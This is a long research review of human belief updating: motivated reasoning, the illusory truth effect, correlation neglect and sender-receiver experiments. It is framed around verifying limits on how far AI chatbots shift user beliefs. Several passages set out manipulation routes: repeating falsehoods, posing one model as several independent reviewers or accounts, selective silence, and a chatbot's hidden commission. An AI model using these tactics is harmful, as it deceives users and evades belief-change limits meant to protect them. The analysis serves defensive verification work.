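Grether's rule predicts that making a signal rarer by the same proportion under each hypothesis won't change people's beliefs after they see it, because the likelihood ratio stays the same. The same prediction follows if a wish to believe adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed in which this change did affect people's average beliefs. That result favours distrust as part of the explanation for how people update, but it doesn't rule out motives, because a person can distrust a source and also dislike what it tells her.

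### Tests for motivated reasoning

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) tests for motivated reasoning by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. Participants estimated quantities such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each participant then received a message saying that the answer was above, or below, her guess. The message came either from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong, and she had to judge how likely it was to be from True News.

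Someone who thinks both directions are equally likely should trust both messages equally, even if she underweights evidence or neglects her prior, because the direction of a message is no evidence about its source. Yet the 897 participants who preferred one of the two main parties gave messages that favoured their own party trust ratings 9.1 percentage points higher, on average, than messages that favoured the other (standard error 0.6). At the average rating, the gap is about half a bit. It was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. Ratings for neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

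Distrust of a particular source can't easily explain the gap, since participants didn't know which source had sent the message. They could have taken "Fake News" to mean a source biased against their party, but Thaler found that this could not account for the main effect. It is harder to rule out that people guessed hastily, then thought again when the message arrived and moved towards their party's view. In that case their original guess was not the middle of their beliefs. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones, which is some evidence that they didn't reflect more on one kind than the other.

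Half the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow it if it favoured their party, but this difference became small and statistically insignificant once Thaler controlled for how much they trusted the message. Wanting to believe something may therefore affect people's beliefs by changing whom they trust. If so, measuring a user's trust in a chatbot would not separate her distrust from her motives, because her motives would already have affected her trust.

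Tappin and colleagues found little such bias when the signals did carry information. Their participants rated 16 political statements, saw the word TRUE or FALSE after each one, and later rated them again. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, and sees TRUE from a source that is right two times in three, should move to 75%. Participants did not consistently move too far after politically welcome signals and too little after unwelcome ones in either study. Those who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came somewhat closer to the Bayesian benchmark, with rank correlations of −0.20 and −0.18 between their scores and the size of their errors in percentage points. This is evidence against the popular idea that clever partisans are the most biased.

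Several differences could explain why the results disagree with Thaler's. Tappin and colleagues chose partisan statements but avoided entrenched disputes such as gun control. They also didn't remind participants of the signals before the second rating, so forgetting could have obscured the pattern. Thaler argues that studies with informative signals often miss motivated reasoning because people's general underreaction to evidence is so much larger. Also, if a person's wishes lower her opinion of a signal's accuracy, her response will look unbiased against a benchmark calculated from that opinion.

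When only money is at stake, people seem to treat good and bad news alike. *Belief updating* reports an experiment with 222 participants in London and Berlin. A virtual die selected one of two urns with known odds, and participants saw five balls drawn from it, reporting after each how likely they thought each urn was. Some participants would receive £10 if one urn had been selected and 10 pence if the other had. They responded no more strongly to balls that favoured the £10 urn than to those that favoured the other. None of 45 comparisons between beliefs based on equivalent information was significant at the 5% level, and average updating was close to Bayes' rule.

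Most individuals' estimated responses to evidence lay between zero and 3.5 times the Bayesian amount. A person at the top of that range who started at 20% and saw a review with a likelihood ratio of 3 would jump to 92%. Each estimate relies on only about 25 draws, so some of this variation is noise.

The bonus also gave people a reason to misreport. A participant hoping for £10 could insure herself by understating the chance of the £10 urn, because her accuracy payment would then be higher if she lost the bonus. People who saw their combined payments in one table reported lower chances of the £10 urn than people with identical incentives who saw only the accuracy payments. To correct for this, the experimenters also asked everyone about events with known probabilities and measured how far their reports differed from those probabilities. After the correction, the two groups' beliefs were similar.

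People responded more strongly to good news in some other experiments, more strongly to bad news in others, and equally to both in the rest. Many of these experiments concerned people's beliefs about their own intelligence or looks. A verifier therefore can't measure the strength of motivated reasoning on one subject and assume it is the same on another. An investor who cares only about her returns may give good and bad news about a fund equal weight, but she may not if she has recommended the fund to her friends.

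### Goals and errors

Guaranteeing that people won't make worse decisions requires distinguishing mistakes from unusual preferences. Suppose a saver talks to a chatbot and then chooses investment A, which earns less than B. She may have misjudged the returns, or she may prefer A for some other reason. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions by itself.

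In this model, a reward function R represents what a person wants, and a planner p turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and can't infer R from it alone, because for any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from R, even if it does so by ignoring R. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

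Scientists who face many possible explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that some of the simplest accounts of a person are absurd:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she always picks the worst option.
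- She wants nothing in particular and just behaves as she does.

A realistic account of her goals and biases takes more words than any of these. Reversing both her goals and her way of pursuing them gives another account that is about equally simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to define manipulation as pushing a person into situations where her behaviour serves her goals very badly. If an observer concludes that she wants to do whatever she does, nothing can count as manipulation by that definition.

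Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planning that don't come from the data. People often agree on when someone else is being irrational, so they seem to share such assumptions already, and a developer could try to write them down. Resource rationality might supply some of them, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

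A more practical response is to design experiments in which goals and beliefs have different effects. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, consider people who aim at a target and fall short. They may expect targets to be close or dislike the effort of a longer throw. When the target is harder to see, they rely more on their expectations, but their dislike of effort doesn't change. In simulations, 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility separated the explanations better than 90 trials at one level. A researcher could similarly give the saver vague and then precise information about returns. If the saver chose A because of a mistaken prior, precise information should change her mind, but it shouldn't if she has another reason to like A.

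Inferring a person's prior from their behaviour works only if the researcher assumes that people form beliefs by Bayes' rule and plan their actions to minimise some cost. When Straub and colleagues analysed real data from a task in which people had to produce a given force, assuming different cost functions led to very different estimates of the same person's prior.

A guarantee that limits only what people do, like the £50 cap on the payment assistant, avoids the problem because all the accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann compare predict the same behaviour. But to prove that an investment adviser leaves the saver no worse off, a verifier would have to assume something about the saver's goals.

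## Repetition and sources that share an origin

An exact repeat is one of the few messages outside an urn experiment whose likelihood ratio is easy to state. Suppose a website shows a reader the claim that a supplement works, then shows it to her again. If the website would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, the second message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an ideal Bayesian's belief does not change. If the repeat raises a real reader's belief, she has departed from Bayes' rule, whatever her prior. A limit on how much evidence a system presents does not prevent it from presenting the same evidence again.

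### The illusory truth effect

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated each time and others appeared only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, but did not change for the others.

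The best estimate of the effect's size comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, people judged repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect was small and varied a lot between studies. It was 0.41 for ordinary factual statements and 0.17 for news headlines.

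*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repeating false statements, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", made them seem truer even to people who later identified the correct answer.

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found the effect with fabricated political headlines. They showed 949 people 12 headlines, half of them fabricated, laid out as Facebook posts, and asked whether they would share each one. A few minutes later, participants rated the accuracy of these headlines and 12 new ones on a four-point scale. Fabricated headlines averaged 1.77 if people had seen them before and 1.65 if they had not, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Hardly anyone believed the fabricated headlines, but 73 people rated the repeated ones as accurate on average, compared with 38 for the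 new ones. Repetition also raised accuracy ratings for headlines that went against the participant's own politics.

In another of their experiments, repetition made no difference to absurd statements such as "The earth is a perfect square", which averaged 1.13 on a six-point scale when repeated and 1.11 when new. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, later concluded from a simulation and a further experiment that repetition raises belief in all statements, but that the increase is easiest to see for ambiguous ones. Both results could be right if repetition multiplies the odds of every statement by a similar factor. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 takes a belief from 50% to 60%, but from 1% only to 1.5%, which a six-point scale would not pick up. Repeating an absurd claim could therefore exceed a limit on belief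 change stated in log odds without visibly changing anyone's rating.

These ratings may not measure beliefs people would act on. Someone with no idea whether the zipper was invented in Norway may rate the claim as true because it sounds familiar, then give it no more thought. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, repeated exposure to false anti-vaccine headlines raised their average accuracy rating from 2.18 to 2.56 but didn't change people's intentions to get vaccinated. Repetition may therefore be a bigger threat to a guarantee about beliefs than to one about decisions.

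### How the effect grows

Most studies repeat a statement only once or twice. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed statements up to 27 times. In their second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and some new ones on a six-point scale.

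| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

A single earlier showing produced half of the total rise in perceived truth, and the differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were not statistically significant. Hassan and Barber conclude that perceived truth grows with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. A person who treated each repeat as new evidence would instead gain the same number of bits every time. On these figures, a chatbot could mislead someone more by saying many false things twice each than by saying one false thing 27 times.

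A verifier could try to enforce a rule against repetition by searching for repeated wording, but Ye and colleagues found that paraphrases worked at least as well as exact copies. The rule would also have to cover repetition across conversations. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. The effect of repetition shrank over time but was still present after a month.

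A developer also cannot rely on the average effect of repetition. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) analysed 108,600 truth judgements collected over 33 days and found large differences between people in the size of the effect, which behaved like a stable trait. A system that talks to the same user for months could learn how susceptible she is.

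### Warnings and accuracy prompts

Ye and colleagues compared the size of the effect under different conditions at the first reading.

| What happened at the first reading | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statement | 0.47 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating its interest | 0.42 |
| They judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| They had a general warning that some statements were false | 0.34 |
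| They had no such warning | 0.44 |
| Something indicated that this statement was false | −0.18 |
| Nothing indicated whether it was true | 0.43 |

Ye and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between warning and no warning once they allowed for other features of the studies. A small print notice that "this assistant can make mistakes" is a warning of this kind, so it probably does little to offset repetition. Information about the particular statement reversed the effect on average, so that people trusted repeated falsehoods less than new statements. Feedback that a statement was false worked well, while simple labels made no reliable difference, although few studies tested either. For half their participants, Pennycook and colleagues marked the fabricated headlines "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag made people somewhat more sceptical in general, but repetition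 still raised the ratings of tagged headlines by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 without the tag.

Getting people to think about accuracy at the start looks more promising. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, people who first rated headlines for interest later judged them more accurate than new ones, but people who first rated them for truthfulness did not. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same with both little and heavy advertising. But Ye and colleagues report that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. The protection also depends on what the user is doing. Someone checking a fact before a purchase may already be judging accuracy, while someone chatting to pass the time probably isn't, and a guarantee has to hold for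 both.

### Repetition as weak evidence

Defenders of human rationality can reply that repetition is evidence of truth if true statements circulate more than false ones. Suppose a person comes across 30% of true statements a second time, but only 20% of false ones. Recognising a statement then gives her a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of its truth, which should raise her confidence in it from 50% to 60%. Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A Referential Theory of the Truth Effect*, similarly argue that the mental process that makes repeated statements seem truer should generally lead to valid beliefs.

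Some findings fit this account. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* reports that telling people a statement had been repeated affected how true they thought it was, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on repeated sentences being easier to read. Ye and colleagues also cite work in which people learned to associate ease of reading with falsehood, after which repetition made statements seem less true. Yet the effect of repetition was about the same size whether most statements in a study were true or false. People apparently apply a rule of thumb they already have without checking whether it suits the statements they are shown.

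The reply is a fair defence of the people, but it does not justify a bound that assumes they are ideal Bayesians. The rule of thumb works when repetition reflects how many others have found a claim worth passing on. A system that chooses what to repeat can break that connection. If it repeats everything it says, true or false, the correct likelihood ratio for a repeat is 1, but the user still multiplies her odds by 1.5. Repetition may also increase the weight she gives to whatever the system says next, since *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found that people who repeat statements seem more credible. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people believed experts and reliable news outlets more than laypeople and dubious ones, but earlier exposure raised belief in a statement whatever its source, so judging the source doesn't always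 protect a person from the effect of repetition.

Repeating a claim openly can backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview contained the same claim about microcredit up to seven times. The repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also led readers to suspect that someone was trying to persuade them and to trust the speaker less. A sender can avoid that suspicion by having several apparently unconnected speakers make the claim.

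### Three reports from one source

Suppose three websites each report that the supplement works, and each report would have a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If each site ran its own test, the ratios multiply to 8, and a reader who starts at 20% should move to 67%. But if the second and third sites copied the first, their reports would have followed it whether or not the supplement worked. The correct ratio is then 2, and she should move only to 33%.

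A reader who doesn't notice the copying and goes to 67% shows correlation neglect, and her belief ends up two bits too high. In general, if she gives each copy full weight,

gap = (number of reports − 1) × bits of evidence in one report

With ten copies the gap is nine bits. She would be 99.6% sure on evidence that justifies 33%.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people make this mistake when they have everything they need to avoid it. Their participants estimated an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. Participants saw A's estimate directly, plus reports from three intermediaries, which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively. Suppose the four estimates are 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best guess is their average, 7.75. The participant sees 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.9, because A's high figure is in all four. She can correct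 for this with simple arithmetic. For example, the first intermediary reported 10.5, so B's estimate must be 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9.

Many participants averaged what they saw, or came close to it, while others worked out the underlying estimates. Most had the mathematical skill to do so. When Enke and Zimmermann drew their attention to the independent estimates behind the reports, their answers improved a great deal. This is encouraging for a system that discloses where its information comes from, but the disclosure has to direct the user to the shared origin. Many participants went wrong even though they already knew how the intermediaries produced their reports.

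### Wishful judgements about copies

Outside the laboratory, people often can't tell whether two reports share an origin, and what they want to believe may affect their guess. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave 601 people a short IQ test, then showed each person two reports on whether they had scored in the top half. Each report was right two-thirds of the time, so its likelihood ratio was 2. The second report had a 50% chance of being a copy of the first.

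If the two reports agree, they have a combined ratio of 2 if the second is a copy and 4 if it is new. For someone who doesn't know which, the ratio is

(½ × 2/3 + ½ × 4/9) / (½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1/9) = 2.5

This is nearer to 2 than to 4 because agreement is itself a sign of copying. After seeing two matching reports, a Bayesian would put the chance that the second was new at between 25% and 40%, depending on her prior. Participants put it too high. Those who had scored in the bottom half gave an average of 49% after two favourable reports and 46% after two unfavourable ones. Among all participants with matching reports, those with good news thought the second report about 4 percentage points more likely to be new than those with bad news did, after allowing for the correct answer in each case. The bias disappeared when another 601 people saw reports about the draw of a ball instead of their own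 intelligence.

The four-point bias is small, and it didn't noticeably distort what people concluded about their scores. It could matter more with more copies. Suppose an assistant shows a user's business plan to five "reviewers" that are all the same model under different names. She then has four chances to mistake a copy for an independent opinion, and she would probably be more inclined to do so if the reviews were good.

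One error can also hide another, as it did for Bolte and Fan's participants. They underestimated the copying, but two matching reports changed their odds by a factor of only about 1.8, less than the correct 2.5, because people tend to underreact to evidence in general. A reader who gives every report half its proper weight but treats copies as new would double her odds after seeing two copies of a report with a likelihood ratio of 2, which is correct. After ten copies, her odds would have risen by a factor of 32, when the correct factor is still 2. A developer who tested the system with only two copies would miss this error.

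She may not go that far. People in the card experiments paid little attention to sample size, so a tenth favourable report may change her belief less than the second did. But a developer would need evidence from reports in words before relying on this effect.

### What a sender can gain

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin found that a sender who can send many related messages gains a lot from correlation neglect, and the case of the judge and the prosecutor shows why. If 30% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can get an ideal Bayesian judge to convict at most 60 of every 100.

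Now suppose the prosecutor runs one investigation and issues its result as several reports, apparently from different laboratories. The investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and some share of the innocent ones. The judge knows that share but thinks each laboratory did its own work, so she multiplies the reports' likelihood ratios and convicts if the product reaches 7/3. The more copies he issues, the weaker each can be, so he can design an investigation that incriminates more innocent people.

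| Copies of the report | Innocent defendants each report incriminates | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 65% | 76 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 83 | 53 |
| 10 | 92% | 94 | 64 |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 69 |

With 100 copies of the report, the prosecutor gets almost everyone convicted using an investigation that is nearly worthless. Each copy carries about 0.012 bits of evidence, and so do all 100 together, since they are the same report, but the judge's belief shifts by 1.2 bits. A verifier that capped the evidence in each message would let the reports through, and so would one that correctly added up the evidence in the whole conversation.

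A verifier can close this loophole by counting every copy as new evidence. A hundred reports of 0.012 bits then use up 1.2 bits of the allowance, which is as far as the judge moves. Under this rule, nobody has to decide which messages share an origin. The rule is strict, because a system that reminds a patient of the same sound advice every day would soon reach its limit. It also does not cover the illusory truth effect. A bare assertion that the system would make whether or not it was true carries no evidence, so repeating it would use none of the allowance, although research on trivia statements suggests that the repeats would still have an effect.

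### Repetition through a network

The verifier's count also misses copies that reach the user through other people. In *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Uni-Dimensional Opinions*, Zwiebel, Vayanos and DeMarzo use the term "persuasion bias" for the failure to allow for repetition. They model a group whose members talk repeatedly and treat what they hear each time as new information.

Three friends, Ann, Beth and Carol, each make an equally reliable estimate of what percentage of people a supplement helps. Ann's estimate is 60%, and Beth's and Carol's are both 30%, so the best combined estimate is 40%. Ann talks to both of the others, but they don't talk to each other. In each round, each friend averages her own estimate with those she hears.

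| Round | Ann | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Eventually | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

After one round, Ann has heard all three estimates and has reached the correct figure. She should stay there, and the others should adopt her view. In the second round she hears 45% from both friends and moves up, without realising that half of each friend's new opinion is her own original estimate. In the end her original estimate counts for 3/7 of the group's opinion and each of the others' for 2/7, though all three were equally reliable. In Zwiebel and colleagues' model, influence therefore depends on a person's position in the network as well as on her accuracy. In laboratory experiments with small networks, people also failed to allow for repetition, though the results differ on which positions gain the most influence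 from it.

Suppose all three friends use the same averaging rule but also follow an account that says 100% in every round. Their opinions climb towards 100%, however reliable their own estimates were, because the account's figure is included in every average and nothing they say affects it. The rule doesn't allow for people growing suspicious or ceasing to listen, as they probably would. But an operator could make suspicion less likely by running several accounts that appear to discuss the matter and gradually agree.

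If a guarantee covers one chatbot and is checked one conversation at a time, each of an operator's accounts could stay within its limit while their combined effect on a user went far beyond it. The specification would have to set one limit for everything an operator sends a person across all its accounts, and the verifier would need a record of those messages. Even then, the limit would not account for copying between operators. A user who asks three companies' chatbots the same question may mistake their agreement for three independent opinions when all three got the answer from the same web page.

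## Whether people discount sources with a stake in the outcome

A salesman's praise for his own product is weaker evidence than the same praise from a stranger, because he would probably praise it whether or not it was good. A Bayesian receiver allows for this by estimating how likely each message would be, given what the sender wants. The theorems that limit what a sender can do to an ideal Bayesian assume that she estimates these likelihoods correctly. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play senders and receivers whose interests conflict.

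### What the receiver should believe

Suppose a sender draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. He looks at it and sends a message to a receiver, who then guesses the ball's colour. The receiver earns $2 if she is right, and the sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. With no information, she thinks there is a one in three chance of red, so she guesses blue.

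If the sender can say anything he likes, which economists call cheap talk, he will say "red" every time, so she should ignore him.

Suppose a ball is either red or blue, and a woman knows that the man holding it wants her to think it is red. If he can show her the ball or stay silent, but can't lie, he will show her every red ball. She should therefore take silence to mean that the ball is blue.

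He does better if he can commit to a policy before he draws, like the prosecutor who designs his investigation in advance. He promises to say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. "Red" then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her belief that the ball is red to 50%, just enough for her to guess red. A rule against lying would not change this result, because he could stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, and show her the rest. Her belief would still be 50% whenever he is silent.

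In practice, a sender may be able to break his promise. Suppose he promises to report a ball's color honestly, but the promise binds him only some of the time, and otherwise he always says "red". The receiver starts with a one-in-three belief that the ball is red. If the promise binds him 80% of the time, he says "red" for 20% of blue balls, so the likelihood ratio is 5 and hearing "red" should raise her belief to 71%. If it binds him 20% of the time, the ratio is only 1.25, and she should move to 38% and still guess blue. A receiver who fully trusted the promise would be certain of red in both cases.

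### Talk, disclosure and commitment in one experiment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) had 384 students play this game. The sender announced a policy for how often he would send each message for each colour of ball. He then saw the ball and could privately change his message. The receiver saw the policy and knew the chance (20%, 80% or 100%) that it would apply instead of the sender's private change. In half of the versions senders could lie, and in the other half they could only tell the truth or send an empty message. Everyone played 25 rounds with changing partners and learned the outcome after each one. The main results come from the last ten rounds.

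Receivers gave the policy more weight when it was more binding. When it always applied, they guessed red much more often if the policy made the message strong evidence for red. When it applied only 20% of the time, the policy made little difference to their guesses. In the versions where senders could not lie, receivers treated silence the same way. People can therefore allow for a sender's temptation to break his word, at least when they know exactly what he is paid for and how often he can break it.

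Receivers were much less accurate about how far to adjust. In a simpler version with two messages and a binding policy, an ideal Bayesian would always guess red when the evidence made it more likely than not, and never otherwise. Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the probability was above one half and 11% of the time when it was below. Most people behaved as if they guessed red once the probability passed a personal threshold, but only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the Bayesian one. Some required too much evidence before guessing red, and others too little.

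Whether receivers tended to be too trusting or too sceptical depended on the setting. When the sender could lie and his policy applied only 20% of the time, every receiver who clearly departed from the Bayesian threshold was too easily persuaded. In a 2019 version of the paper, Fréchette and colleagues describe receivers as excessively sceptical when senders could lie but were mostly bound by their policies. A developer therefore can't assume that people will always discount an interested source by at least the Bayesian amount, or that users will give full credit to an honest policy that the developer publishes and keeps to.

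The word "red" itself also made receivers slightly more likely to guess red, even after Fréchette and colleagues controlled for the strength of the evidence. The adjusted versions of Bayes' rule that de Clippel and Zhang studied can't produce this effect.

The table shows how informative the senders' messages were, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses an ideal Bayesian would have made from those messages. The correlation is 1 if every guess would be right and 0 if the guesses would be unrelated to the ball's colour.

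| Chance that the announced policy applies | Lying allowed: predicted | Lying allowed: observed | No lying: predicted | No lying: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. Receivers learned less from the messages than an ideal Bayesian would have. With a fully binding policy, the correlation between the ball and receivers' actual guesses was 0.22 when senders could lie and 0.68 when they couldn't.

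The largest departure from the theory is in the bottom row, where a ban on lying more than doubled the information sent, although the theory predicted no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who failed to use their power to commit. About a third of the strategies showed this failure when the policy applied 80% of the time. Senders using these strategies announced that they would say "red" whatever the colour if they were allowed to lie, so the receiver learned nothing. Under the ban, they announced that they would reveal every red ball, and the receiver could always work out the colour.

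Forbidding an AI system from ever stating a falsehood may help less than the same rule did in the experiment, where part of the benefit came from human senders' mistakes. A system that had learned to exploit selective silence would come closer to the predicted figures, in which the rule has no benefit once the sender can commit fully.

The receivers' errors gave them some protection, because many were unmoved by evidence that was only just strong enough, so a sender did best by offering stronger evidence. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable policy when lying was possible would have produced a correlation of 0.60. That corresponds to admitting to about 63% of blue balls, compared with 50% for a sender who faces ideal Bayesians.

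### Claims that nobody can check

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, studied cheap talk with a range of conflicts of interest. The sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the true number. The sender wanted her to choose a number higher than the true one by a fixed amount that both of them knew.

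The theory predicts that receivers will rely less on the message as this amount grows, and that when the amount is 4, they will ignore the message and choose 5 every time. The table compares the predicted and observed correlations between the message and the receiver's choice. The predicted correlations assume that the players share as much information as the theory allows.

| How far above the truth the sender wants the choice to be | Predicted reliance on the message | Observed reliance |
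|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.54 |

Receivers trusted senders less as their interests diverged, but still trusted them too much. The excess trust in the last two rows was statistically significant. In the last row, receivers earned an average of 65.8 points, but would have earned 71.6 by choosing 5 every time.

Receivers could still gain from listening if they discounted the messages, because senders were also more honest than predicted. When a sender who wanted an answer 4 too high said "5", the true number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1. The best response was to choose 3, which would have earned about 80 points on average, compared with about 70 for believing the message and choosing 5.

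### Silence and selected evidence

Inferring bad news from silence takes several steps when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a laboratory grades supplements from 1 to 5, with equal numbers in each grade, and sellers can choose whether to publish their grade. Sellers with a 5 will publish it. The remaining sellers then average 2.5, so those with a 4 will publish too. That lowers the average to 2, and so on until only sellers with a 1 are silent. But if buyers assume that an unpublished grade is a 3, sellers with a 1 or a 2 benefit from staying silent. Without being told anything false, buyers then overestimate these products by 1.5 grades on average.

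Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found this kind of error in a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to respond more favourably to silence withheld more.

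Fréchette and colleagues cite similar evidence from shops, in a study by Mathios of salad dressings in the United States. Before the law required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings carried them, while a range of high-fat dressings did not. When labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabelled dressings had the highest fat content, they should have learned little from the new labels.

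An AI shopping assistant that leaves out a laptop's poor battery life relies on the same error. A user would have to notice the omission before she could draw any conclusion from it. In the laboratory this step is easy, because the receiver knows exactly what the sender could have disclosed.

Selected evidence is harder to discount because the sender provides something. Suppose 60% of users seem to improve if a supplement works and 40% seem to improve if it doesn't. A success story from one randomly chosen user then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the supplement working. If the seller instead asks five users and publishes a success story whenever he finds one, he will have one to publish 99% of the time if the supplement works and 92% of the time if it doesn't, so the ratio is only 1.07.

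*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which researchers could use private information to select a favourable sample, and evaluators decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, the power to select sometimes harms researchers because evaluators allow for it, but in the experiment it always helped researchers. This suggests that evaluators discounted selected samples too little, though random errors might have the same effect. Evaluators gained from researchers' power to select when they were initially neutral or leaned towards approval, and lost when they initially leaned against it.

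Being able to check one of a sender's claims may help less than expected. In Burdea, Montero and Sefton's *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2020), senders made claims about two numbers from 1 to 9, and receivers tried to accept only pairs that added up to at least 11. The receiver chose which number to check in one version, and the sender chose which to reveal in the other. A receiver's best equilibrium strategy was to accept if either number was at least 7, which gives the right answer for 66 of the 81 possible pairs. Senders usually exaggerated the lower number. Receivers did about equally well in both versions, but fell short of the best result in each.

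### Warnings that an AI adviser has an aim

In these games, receivers know what the sender earns from each choice. Chatbot users usually lack this information, so a developer might try to help them by disclosing it. The 78% reduction that Smith and colleagues found when they disclosed a chatbot's hidden aim is evidence that disclosure can change people's conclusions, not just how much they say they trust the chatbot.

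It is hard to say whether 78% was too much or too little, because that depends on how often the aim distorts the advice. Suppose an adviser recommends good funds 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. Its recommendation raises an investor's estimate of the chance that a fund is good from 20% to 43%. She then learns that the adviser earns a commission on the fund.

| How often the commission overrides the adviser's judgement | Likelihood ratio of a recommendation | Where she should end | Reduction in the shift |
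|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 43% | None |
| Half the time | 1.46 | 27% | 70% |
| Always | 1 | 20% | 100% |

A 78% reduction would be slightly too large in the middle row and too small in the last. If she knows only that an adviser earns a commission, she can't tell which row applies, and Chandra and colleagues' aware user has the same problem.

Unlike Smith and colleagues' disclosures, a notice about commissions also wouldn't point out the adviser's tactics. Like a warning about repeated falsehoods, it may need to identify the particular advice it affects. A guarantee that relied on the notice would require testing its exact wording on the people who will see it and measuring their beliefs. If they reported less trust but still bought the fund, the notice would have failed.

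### Practice and senders who also learn

Feedback seems to help people learn what a sender's silence means. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough of silence when they got no feedback. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, receivers got feedback after every round, and senders revealed nearly everything when they couldn't lie and could barely commit. The experiments differed in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

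Repetition helped much less in cheap-talk games. Cai and Wang ran one session for 31 rounds, telling both players the true number after each, and found no clear trend towards the theory's predictions. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Nguyen on commitment, in which people played a simplified game 80 times. Many senders behaved optimally, given how receivers responded, by hiding some information. The simpler game, rather than repetition, may explain this, but the result doesn't support the idea that practice mainly protects the receiver.

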